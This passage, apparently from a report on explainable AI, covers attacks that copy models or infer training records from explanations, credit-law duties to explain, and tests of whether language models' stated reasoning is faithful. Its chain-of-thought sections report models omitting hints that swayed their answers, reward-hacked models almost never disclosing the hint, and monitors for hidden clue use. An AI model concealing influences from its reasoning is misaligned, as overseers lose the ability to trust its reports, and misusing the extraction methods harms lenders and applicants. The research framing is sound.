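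Counterfactuals usually lie just beyond the boundary, so a copy trained on them can put the boundary slightly in the wrong place. *DualCF* (2022) corrects this by also requesting a counterfactual of the counterfactual, which lies just on the other side. *SoK* reports that newer attacks can recover some decision trees exactly from counterfactuals. Aïvodji and colleagues found that giving several different counterfactuals for each query made copying even easier, although an applicant would also want a choice of routes to approval.

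### Who was in the training data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on diabetic patients, learning that someone's record was used reveals that the person has diabetes.

In *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019) tested a simple version of this attack. The attacker submits a record, measures how much the attributions vary across its features, and guesses that the record was in the training data if they vary little. This can work because training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model is confident about them and its output changes little around them.

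Suppose the lender converts its score into a probability of repayment, p, with the usual logistic formula. The gradient of p is p × (1 − p) times the weights. For an applicant with p = 0.6, the gradient is (0.144, −0.192), but for one with p = 0.99 it is about (0.006, −0.008). A small gradient therefore indicates a confident prediction, and confident predictions are more common for records the model has memorised.

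The attack succeeded on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. The models for both datasets were much more accurate on their training data than on new records (98% against 52% for the hospital records). The attack did no better than guessing on income records and on a different set of hospital records, where the models had memorised little. It also failed on photographs, because the attributions varied too much from one image to the next.

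Explanations added no information when the attacker already had the model's probabilities. Shokri and colleagues found that combining several sources worked only as well as the best one alone. The extra risk is therefore greatest when an operator withholds probabilities but releases detailed attributions.

An explanation that shows training records directly reveals that those records were in the training data. Shokri and colleagues trained simple models on about 2,000 records and explained each prediction by listing the five records that most influenced it. On one hospital dataset, 63% of the patients in the training data appeared in the explanation of their own record. Every child under ten did, though each training set had only about four. Rare groups were often more exposed, but in an income dataset the rate was 16% for Black people and 21% overall. In a dataset of 1,800 images of dogs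 and fish, an attacker could recover 1,790 by choosing queries that avoided records already found.

*SoK* describes an attack that uses the distance from a record to its counterfactual to infer whether the record was in the training data. On home-equity credit data, the attack identified 5.13% of the people in the training data while wrongly flagging 1% of other people. Guessing would flag 1% of both groups. In several other settings, the attack did little better than guessing.

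Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues (2026), in *DeepLeak*, tested 15 explanation methods on images and report up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier work had found. In their first tests, a standard attack on seven methods identified only 0.07% to 0.52% of training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. They then strengthened the attack by building a practice model from part of the target's own training data, which few real attackers would have. They also drew the images the practice model had not been trained on from a different distribution, so some of the gain may come from recognising a different kind of image, which is easier than recognising a training image.

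An explanation can also reveal the record it explains. Anyone who has copied the loan score's weights, 0.6 and −0.8, and sees the first applicant's SHAP values, (0.6, −0.4), can divide each value by its weight to learn that her savings are 1.0 and her debt is 0.5. *SoK* cites work that does the same for linear regression in general and estimates private inputs for more complex models. Limiting queries would not protect her if someone intercepted her letter.

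### What protection costs

Suppose the lender adds bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each number in the gradient. One query no longer reveals the weights. But if the noise is fresh each time, a competitor can average 100 explanations and reduce the typical error to 0.03. An applicant usually gets only one explanation. About 32% of applicants would be told that savings mattered more than debt, even though the true gradient ranks debt first. Two identical applicants would get different rankings about 43% of the time.

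The lender could instead draw the noise once and use it for everyone. If every applicant receives (0.9, −0.6), averaging no longer helps the competitor and the explanation is perfectly stable, but it is wrong for everyone. Fresh noise also makes explanations less faithful, and it makes them less stable. Neither method protects the model if the lender also returns exact scores, since three of them are enough to recover it.

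In experiments on real models, mild noise often did little to prevent copying. Milli and colleagues copied networks almost as easily from SmoothGrad as from plain gradients. In another attack covered by *SoK*, adding simple noise to the explanations changed the copy's accuracy by at most 0.65 percentage points. Differential privacy, which adds enough noise to limit how much any one record can affect the result, was more effective. When researchers used it to generate counterfactuals, the copies agreed with the original about as rarely as copies made without counterfactuals. *Explanations Leak* (2026) warns that differential privacy may also make explanations less useful.

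Ben Hmida and colleagues report a much better trade-off. They capped extreme attributions, set weak ones to zero and added noise, or adjusted a method's own settings. This cut leakage by 46.5% to 95% and reduced usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. However, they measured usefulness as explanation stability, meaning how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. A constant explanation would score perfectly on this measure while leaking nothing. They also tried a measure of faithfulness, but dropped it because its values differed too widely between methods. Their result is good evidence that an operator can reduce leakage and keep explanations stable, but it doesn't establish whether those explanations still describe the model.

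Shokri and colleagues found a similar trade-off in existing methods. Their attack did no better than guessing against LIME or SmoothGrad, and they attribute this to the unrealistic inputs these methods rely on. They suggest this resistance may be a flaw, because the explanations of a model that has memorised its training records ought to show it. The resistance may not last, since *SoK* reports that a later attack on images worked against both methods, although much of its strength came from repeated queries.

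Withholding explanations offers limited protection, since attackers can build their own by querying the system. Limiting queries is more promising for a lender that checks identities, since nobody can easily submit 1,000 real loan applications, but less so for a public website that quotes provisional decisions. Aïvodji and colleagues note that an attacker could spread 1,000 queries over many accounts and look like ordinary users.

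A lender can also give applicants less detail. "Your debt was too high" can be true and stable without revealing the weight or the threshold. But applicants can't learn from it how much debt to repay, and it makes errors in the formula much harder to find.

### What the law requires

American credit law mostly requires only a short explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses an application must give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, but does not require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

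The regulation does not require stable reasons, and the commentary accepts more than one way of choosing them. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose the lender raises its threshold from 0 to 0.5 and refuses someone with savings of −0.5 and debt of 0.3. Savings contribute −0.30 to the score and debt contributes −0.24. Both contributions average 0 over all applicants, so savings are the main reason by the first method. If savings and debt are independent and normally distributed, applicants at the threshold average 0.18 from savings and 0.32 from debt. The refused applicant falls short of these averages by 0.48 and 0.56, so debt is the main reason by the second method.

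The lender could list both here. When there are 21 features and room for about four reasons, changing the explanation method could drop a reason from the notice. An unstable explanation can therefore satisfy Regulation B as long as each notice is accurate, but a manipulated one that names a decoy or leaves out a principal reason cannot. Enforcing this is harder because the applicant sees only the notice.

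The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the personal data. A complex formula would not suffice, but it could be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

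That is close to a counterfactual explanation, the kind from which two applicants could reconstruct the loan rule. The Court did not let companies refuse to explain on that ground alone. A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the customer may see. This limits what competitors can learn from customers' letters, but the protection depends on how well the authority understands the material, and it could still misread something like the bank's disguised formula.

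A manipulated explanation would fail the Court's test because it does not describe the principles actually applied. An explanation with so much added noise that it gives the wrong main factor would fail for the same reason. Ordinary instability is less clear-cut. The judgment does not require similar customers to receive similar explanations, and two different counterfactuals can both be true. But a customer who cannot tell which differences mattered could reasonably argue that the information was not meaningful.

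The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds separate duties for high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 15 requires these systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. This does not require a system to give equivalent cases the same decision, since its accuracy could stay the same from year to year while its decisions on individual applicants changed. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's outputs, and lists adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality among the threats to address where appropriate.

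If an explanation counts as a system output, Article 15 arguably covers an outsider who alters a scan to shift its heat map. It would not cover an operator that manipulates its own explanations, because the wording refers to unauthorised third parties. It also sets no limit on how much an explanation may change between similar inputs.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, but only when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and EU law does not already provide such a right. An unstable explanation could probably meet this requirement if it were accurate, but a false account of the main elements would not. The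 organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, even if it bought the system from someone else, so a bank could pass on a manipulated explanation without knowing it.

The two articles also conflict, since detailed explanations under Article 86 can help attackers carry out the confidentiality attacks that Article 15 requires developers to resist. Lenders have time to prepare, because the amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply to lenders, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties but depends on their definition of a high-risk system.

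### Explanations and appeals

These rights are useful partly because they help people challenge a wrong decision, but an explanation can also persuade people not to challenge it. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, describes a study of 859 UK adults by researchers in Dublin. Participants imagined that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

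On a seven-point scale, intention to appeal averaged 5.26 without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. Confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

The rulings in the study were imagined, so people facing a real loss might be more determined to appeal. The study also compared giving an explanation with giving none, and did not test whether false explanations work as well as true ones. But if respect accounts for most of the effect, a courteous false explanation might discourage appeals about as well as a true one. An operator that gives a manipulated explanation could then face fewer of the appeals that might expose it.

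## The reasons language models state for their decisions

A language model that refuses a loan can also state reasons for the refusal. It writes these reasons word by word, the same way it writes the decision, and can include a factor that had no effect or omit the one that decided the case. A feature attribution method such as SHAP instead calculates each factor's contribution from the model's outputs, so it gives the same numbers for any two models with the same outputs.

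The reasoning a model writes before its answer, often called a chain of thought (CoT), can also change the answer, because the model's earlier words are part of the input for its later ones. In Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's moral dilemmas, asking for an explanation first changed many verdicts. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted sentences into models' reasoning, such as a remark that Einstein's name should stay out of the answer because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted it. It concluded that such text shapes the answers and that the models do not disclose the influence.

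A model's stated reasons also vary between runs, as its decisions do. A lender's model could refuse the same applicant twice, giving her debt as the reason the first time and her savings the second. LIME's explanations vary too, but a tester can reduce that variation by drawing more altered copies of the input. Asking a language model for a longer explanation does not make its stated reasons more consistent.

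### The hint test

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change. They count how often the reasoning mentions the hint in only those cases.

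Suppose a model answers 500 questions, and adding a hint changes 120 of its answers to the hinted option. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 30 of those 120 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 380 questions don't count because the hint didn't change the answers, so the reasoning didn't need to mention it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased models towards particular answers, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that the models' explanations did not mention the influence. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran the test on two reasoning models, which are trained to write long reasoning before they answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the biasing hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the hint came with a statement that the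 model had gained unauthorised access to a system, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and R1 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was substantially longer on average, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic then trained a version of Claude on hard mathematics and coding problems, expecting it to rely more on its written reasoning and so mention hints more often. The rate of mentions rose at first but levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios their reasoning mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time.

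### The same test on newer models

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint that all pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds that added text changed 10,276 answers to the hinted option. Claude Sonnet 4, used as the judge, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

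R1 scored 74.8%, nearly double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since the earlier test, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Another possible reason is that Anthropic mixed correct and incorrect hints. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Young's higher figure is therefore poor evidence that R1's reasoning became more faithful.

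The choice of judge matters about as much as the choice of model. Young also scored the cases with a two-stage procedure that searched for key phrases, then passed only unclear cases to a panel of three other models. Sonnet instead assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

| Planted hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, Sonnet | Acknowledged, two-stage procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
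| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion ranks first for faithfulness under the two-stage procedure but second to last when Sonnet is the judge, probably because models often mention the professor and then give independent-sounding grounds for the same answer. A search for key phrases counts this as faithful, but a judge who asks what the answer depended on may not. Young's companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), scored the same 10,276 cases in three ways and got overall faithfulness rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. A single percentage from a hint test is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's instructions.

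Ordinary variation between runs can also lower the rate. Young asked each version of a question only once, so some answers may have changed to the hinted option by chance, and in those cases there was no influence to mention. His sixth hint only moved the target option to first place, and it changed 186 of 5,976 answers. If 186 of the 650 changes in the table's first row happened by chance, the rate for that hint would rise from 35.5% to about 50%.

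The faithfulness rate also does not measure how easily a hint changes a model's answers. Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, far above Seed's 39.7%, but hints changed Qwen's answers about twice as often. For both models, roughly one hinted run in seven ended with a changed answer and no acknowledgement of the hint. That share matters as well as the faithfulness rate to an operator worried about hidden influences.

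An applicant usually sees only the final answer, not the reasoning before it. By a rougher keyword count, the hint came up in the reasoning in about 87.5% of Young's cases, but in the final answer in about 28.6%. For OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes the gap as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that he asked them to select exactly one answer, which left little reason to discuss the hint again. Either way, an operator who passes on only the final text also withholds most of the acknowledgements.

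Outsiders cannot run quite the same test on the newest commercial models, because the large developers show only a summary of the reasoning. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model's verbalised reasoning as a good reflection of its later behaviour. This is the developer's overall judgement and isn't comparable with a rate from a hint test.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

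An explanation can be incomplete but accurate in what it includes. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that failing the hint test may show only that an explanation is incomplete, because no short text could list everything that influenced a large network. They ran the test on three small models and classed at least 80% of the reasoning as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the reasoning that had failed.

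One test replaces all of the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changes, the reasoning contributed to it. By this standard, more than 20% of the failed cases counted as faithful in many settings, and up to 60% in one. The other test, from Martin Tutek and colleagues (2025), retrains the model to forget a single step of the reasoning and checks whether its answer changes. For one of the three models, at least half of the cases that the test could cover passed.

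Both tests show that the reasoning, or the knowledge behind it, affected the answer, but not that the text accurately described that effect. A hint might lead a model to write a false argument for B, which then leads it to answer B. Replacing the argument with dots may well change the answer, but someone reading the argument would still not learn why the model started arguing for B.

Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k responses giving the hinted answer would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% at k = 16 for one model and stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra responses made little difference when the hint was in metadata or visual markers. They interpret the increase with k as evidence that the stated reasons are incomplete, since a model that can mention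 the hint sometimes leaves it out.

The measure rises quickly with more responses, even when mentions are rare. If each response has a 10% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. But an applicant receives only one explanation, which would have a 90% chance of omitting the hint. The results are good evidence that the hint test alone can't establish that all of the reasoning is false, but they are less reassuring for an applicant who needs to know whether a particular factor decided her case.

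### Tasks that require written reasoning

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead suggests treating a model's reasoning as a scratchpad for hard tasks. A model can take in a hint such as "the answer is B" without writing anything down, so there is no strong reason to expect the hint to appear in its reasoning. If the hint takes several steps to work out, the model needs the scratchpad, and the steps should appear there.

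METR tested this with mathematics problems that a model had failed all ten times it tried, so a right answer almost certainly came from the clue. The answers were whole numbers and the problems were not multiple-choice, which made guessing impractical. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to an email about a brainteaser whose solution, plus 4, gave the answer. For each clue, METR estimated the probability the model assigned to the clue's answer without any written reasoning. For the clues copied from Anthropic's experiment, that probability was at least 99% for every model, so no model needed to write anything to use them.

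METR examined 21,272 responses involving clues that models could not use without writing out their reasoning. It found only three in which a model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps of working it out. This standard is weaker than Anthropic's, because a model that writes out the calculation passes even if it claims to have seen the calculation in a dream. When METR required models to mention the clue, they were not reliably faithful even on complex clues.

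METR also had OpenAI's o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, showing it the problem and the model's reasoning and output but not the clue itself. It caught 99.3% of the cases where a model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest solutions. If 100 responses in 10,000 used a clue, it would flag about 99 of them and about 376 honest ones, so most of the flagged responses would be honest. That may be acceptable if a person can check each flagged response.

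Two features of the experiment could make the reasoning look more informative than it would be in practice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many clues more than 85% of the time, so METR added an unnatural prompt to make models use clues more reliably, which may also have made them mention clues more often. Judging is also easier in mathematics, because a model that correctly answers a very hard problem without showing any working is suspicious in itself.

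The reply covers tasks in which a model cannot reach the outcome without writing out steps, and METR is concerned more with planned sabotage than with loan decisions. Judging an application is often easier. A model can infer from a first name that an applicant is probably a woman and lower the application's rating without mentioning either step. Such an influence resembles the simple hints that stated reasoning often fails to mention. If the model refuses the loan and gives plausible reasons about debt, there is no missing calculation from which a reader could detect the influence.

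### Whether the change was strong enough

In other tests, researchers edit the question or the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes. If it stays the same, the reasoning may not have mattered, or the edit may have been too weak to justify a different answer.

Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, rate each edit from 0 to 3. Paraphrases and other changes that do not interfere with the reasoning score 0. An edit scores 1 if it might interfere slightly, 2 if it weakens or removes the support for an answer without clearly pointing to another, and 3 if it clearly shifts support to another available answer. The size of a change is a poor guide to its rating. In their example, changing bacon from a meat to a vegetable alters the meaning a lot but makes no difference to the question. A standard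 measure of distance between texts had almost no correlation with a person's ratings, while the ratings of a language model given the criteria had a correlation of about 0.89.

The scale separates two properties that a single flip rate combines. Responsive self-consistency is the flip rate for edits rated 3, which should be high. An edit that only removes support for an answer does not qualify for a 3, because the answer can reasonably stay the same if no other option has gained support. Robust self-consistency concerns edits rated 0, for which the flip rate should be low, just as rewording should not change a decision.

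Le and colleagues applied the scale to edited reasoning that Tutek and colleagues had produced by inserting one mistake at a time. In every dataset, more than half of the edits scored 0 or 1, and for most of the models fewer than 10% scored 3. Suppose that of 100 edits, 60 are weak and never change the answer, 30 are moderate and change it 6 times, and 10 are strong and change it 6 times. The overall flip rate is 12%, which suggests that the model's answers mostly don't depend on its stated reasoning, but the rate for strong edits alone is 60%.

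Earlier conclusions based on answers staying the same after these edits are therefore unreliable, and may understate how faithful models are. The finding covers only single-step edits to the reasoning of four small models, although the paper's introduction refers to existing datasets in general. It does not undermine the hint test, which counts only cases where the answer changed, or the results Tutek and colleagues got by making models forget a step.

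On school science questions, strong edits to the question changed 84% of Llama 3 8B's answers, and strong edits to one step of its reasoning changed 29%. Edits rated 0 changed roughly 15% and 4%, respectively. Some of the difference between the two kinds of edit is expected, because the question and the other steps still support the old answer after one step is edited. Le and colleagues therefore advise comparing models only under the same kind of edit.

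They also subtract the flip rate for negligible edits from the rate for strong ones to get a single score. This score hides how often a model changes its answers when nothing relevant has changed, which matters to an operator. A model that changes 70% of its answers after strong edits and 1% after negligible ones scores 69, as does a model that changes 89% and 20%, respectively.

### Asking the model what would change its decision

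A model can also write its own counterfactual explanation, which anyone can check by giving the altered case back to the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on film reviews and on pairs of sentences where one may or may not follow from the other. Each model classified a text, tried to change that classification by editing the text as little as possible, and then classified the edited text. The faithfulness score is the share of edits that changed the model's classification.

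The score rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the classification. They may be better at predicting their own decisions, or they may simply be better at writing a review that any competent reader would call negative. The score does not show which explanation is correct.

The faithfulness measure also doesn't penalise exaggerated advice. The second loan applicant, with savings of 0.2 and debt of 0.4, needs to bring her debt below 0.15. Paying off all of it would also work, so an explanation with that advice would count as faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues separately measured how close each edit stayed to the original text, but not whether a smaller edit would have been enough.

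They compared three ways of asking a model for an edit that would change its classification. Keeping the classification and the edit in one conversation gave the highest faithfulness in 12 of 20 settings. Asking the model to identify the key reasons first and then edit those produced smaller edits that matched human evidence better but changed the classification less often. In the abstract, they say more mildly that the method does not consistently improve faithfulness. An auditor who chose a prompt by how sensible the explanations looked could end up with the less faithful one.

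### Explanations that depend on how someone asks

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three models to decide whether two records, such as product listings, described the same thing and to score the importance of each field. One prompt asked directly, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and a third included ten worked examples. For Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rank correlation between the importance scores from two prompts was often between 0 and 0.5. For ChatGPT-5 it averaged about 0.6, which means two prompts ranked about 80% of field pairs in the same order.

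Several of these datasets have only three to five fields, so swapping two fields in a ranking can lower the correlation a lot. Two different rankings can also both be right if they measure different things, as the gradient and gradient times input do for the loan score. The prompts defined the importance score but did not tell the models how to calculate it. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models what procedure they had followed, the answers were largely inconsistent.

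Post-hoc methods that queried the models on altered records gave more trustworthy explanations but took much more computation. Teofili and colleagues reduced that computation by up to a factor of ten by using the models' own explanations to choose which fields to test. This seems a sensible use for stated reasons, since an explanation that points to the wrong field mostly just wastes queries.

*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested what models write about their own state, rather than the reasons they give for decisions. A report is semantically invariant if it stays the same when only the wording around it changes. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 each had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt. With each action, the model rated how aversive its current state was from 1 to 7. It could also use a tool that was described as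 clearing accumulated strain but had no effect on the task.

After a model used the tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the 200 runs succeeded. A neutral tool that reported the system's status produced smaller drops for all four models. The tool's description mattered more than its response. The effect persisted in two of the four models despite an instruction to ignore such language.

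Timing may explain part of the drop, because the description instructed models to use the tool when strain was high, and an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one. But Claude's ratings were still more than 1.3 points lower five actions later, which timing explains less well. Szeider does not settle whether the reports are wrong or correctly track an internal state that wording can change. In either case, a lower rating was not evidence of progress on the task. An operator who routes cases to a person when a model reports uncertainty should check that the report doesn't depend on the wording of the form.

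### Whether the tests suit these explanations

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for the explanations language models write of their own outputs. Most of these tests alter the input and compare the outputs. Herrewijnen and colleagues say this method relies on assumptions that fail for language models, because the models give different outputs on different runs, react to trivial changes in a prompt, and may answer from stored knowledge instead of the input.

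Results vary between runs, but testers can measure the variation. Teofili and colleagues repeated their experiments five times with the temperature at 0, and their average scores typically varied by less than 5%. Individual explanations may have varied more than the averages, so this finding supports testing a model as a whole better than it supports judging a single explanation. To judge a single explanation, a tester needs to run the same case repeatedly.

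Sensitivity to trivial changes is also well established. Le and colleagues found that edits rated 0 often changed more than 20% of answers. A test that removes the reason a model gave therefore needs a control, and Herrewijnen and colleagues say that a test without one would be misleading. If removing the reason changes 60% of the model's answers and a meaningless edit of the same kind changes 20%, the difference is evidence that the reason mattered.

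Herrewijnen and colleagues' point about stored knowledge is harder to answer. They cite models that still classified a text's sentiment after every word expressing it was removed. They accept that this can show an explanation was unfaithful, if the explanation attributed the answer to the removed words. But removing words also creates inputs unlike the model's training data, and an answer can stay the same even if the removed words had determined it. Suppose a lender scores applicants by the higher of two credit ratings and approves scores of at least 0.99. If an applicant has ratings of 1.00 and 0.99, removing the 1.00 doesn't change the approval, even though that rating had set her score.

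The hint test largely avoids this problem because it adds a cause, the hint, instead of removing one, and keeps only the cases where the hint appears to have affected the answer. It can therefore detect when an explanation leaves out the hint without assuming that each part of the input contributes separately. It still needs repeated runs to rule out chance.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no access to the process that produced its answer, so its explanation is unlikely to be real introspection. That would explain many of the failures, but an explanation can be right without introspection. A model might infer from an application that high debt led to the refusal, as an outside observer could. That explanation would be faithful if debt was the cause.

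Herrewijnen and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions, for instance by presenting a doctor with evidence for and against a diagnosis. A doctor can check such arguments against the patient's record without knowing how the model produced them. But a refused loan applicant who asks what to change needs to know what this lender's system responds to. Herrewijnen and colleagues also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so their proposal still needs a test of faithfulness. If the model's stated reason is the applicant's debt, the lender can resubmit her application several times with less debt and several times unchanged, then compare the approval rates.

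## Why a stable output does not show sound reasoning

Many of the tests so far change something that should not matter and count it as a success if the decision stays the same. It is tempting to draw a larger conclusion from that success:

1. A system that reasons soundly keeps its decision when only irrelevant facts change.
2. This system keeps its decision when only irrelevant facts change.
3. Therefore, this system reasons soundly.

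This argument affirms the consequent. Both premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the first premise describes what sound systems do without ruling out that unsound systems do it too.

### Stable systems that ignore the case

A system can be stable because it ignores its input. A lender that refuses everyone has a flip rate of 0 under any rewording, and its decisions are robust to changes of any size. An explainer that gives everyone the same explanation is stable for the same reason. Cohen's kappa gives some sign of the problem, because actual and chance agreement are both 100% and the formula becomes 0 divided by 0. Accuracy may not, since a system that never flags fraud is right 99% of the time if 1% of transactions are fraudulent.

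A lookup table can be just as stable while giving different people different decisions. Suppose a lender draws lots once for each applicant and stores the results by reference number. Rewording the application or reordering the form does not change the reference number, so the decision stays the same. If the table instead stored the decisions of careful loan officers, it would also be accurate for every stored applicant, but it could not be used to assess a new one.

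A shortcut is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not bear on the case. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that recognised horses partly by a photographer's tag, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in a widely used collection. Removing the tag stopped the classifier from detecting a horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a car made the classifier detect one. A classifier like this could keep its answer through noise, dimming and a change of background as long as the tag stayed legible, and it might even have a large certified radius.

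### How much a passed test is worth

Passing a stability test is evidence of sound reasoning if sound systems pass more often than unsound ones, but that evidence can be weak. Suppose an auditor runs a rewording test on 200 systems, half of them sound and half relying on a shortcut. If 95 of the sound systems and 80 of the others pass, a system that passes has a 54% chance (95/175) of being sound, only slightly higher than the 50% chance before the test.

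Suppose the auditor suspects a particular shortcut, such as a watermark, and removes it. If 95 sound systems still pass but only 10 of the others do, the probability that a passing system is sound rises to 95/105, or about 90%.

| Test | Sound systems that pass | Shortcut systems that pass | Chance of soundness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
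| Removing the suspected shortcut | 95% | 10% | 90% | 5% |

An auditor learns more when a system fails the rewording test than when it passes. The probability that a passing system is sound also depends on how common sound systems are. If only one system in ten were sound to begin with, passing the second test would raise that probability to just 51%.

Repeating a weak test adds little evidence when a system passes each time for the same reason. A classifier that reads a watermark, for example, passes the tenth rewording test for the same reason it passed the first. If the same 95 of 100 sound systems and the same 80 of 100 shortcut systems pass every time, passing ten tests raises the probability that a system is sound from 50% to only 54%. If the test results were independent, it would rise to about 85%.

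These pass rates are invented, and an auditor usually has to guess the real ones. The calculation still shows that the auditor should look for a test that the suspected kind of unsound system would probably fail.

### Go programs that lose to a weak player

KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, plays well above the level of human champions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat the adversary.

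The adversary lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late, though a good human player can see the danger. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the attack and beat such programs without a computer's help.

Good play rarely produces these rings, and KataGo's earlier opponents had been trying to play good Go. Its results against them therefore seemed to be excellent evidence that it could judge whether a group of stones was safe, even though they had barely tested it on rings. The network plausibly learned a way of judging safety that works for groups of ordinary shape and fails for rings. Even a very large number of games could not expose this flaw if almost none contained a ring.

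The weakness has been hard to repair. KataGo's developers added positions from the attack to its training, but Wang, Gleave and colleagues found that the adversary could beat the new version too after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring.

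The retrained programs had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general point. Passing a targeted test is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning whenever the developer has trained on that test. If such training lets 70% of shortcut systems pass instead of 10%, the probability that a passing system is sound drops from 90% to 58%.

The losses show that in some positions KataGo's move does not depend on whether the opponent is about to capture a large group, even though this is clearly relevant. They do not show that KataGo reasons badly in every position.

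### Consistent models and medical mistakes

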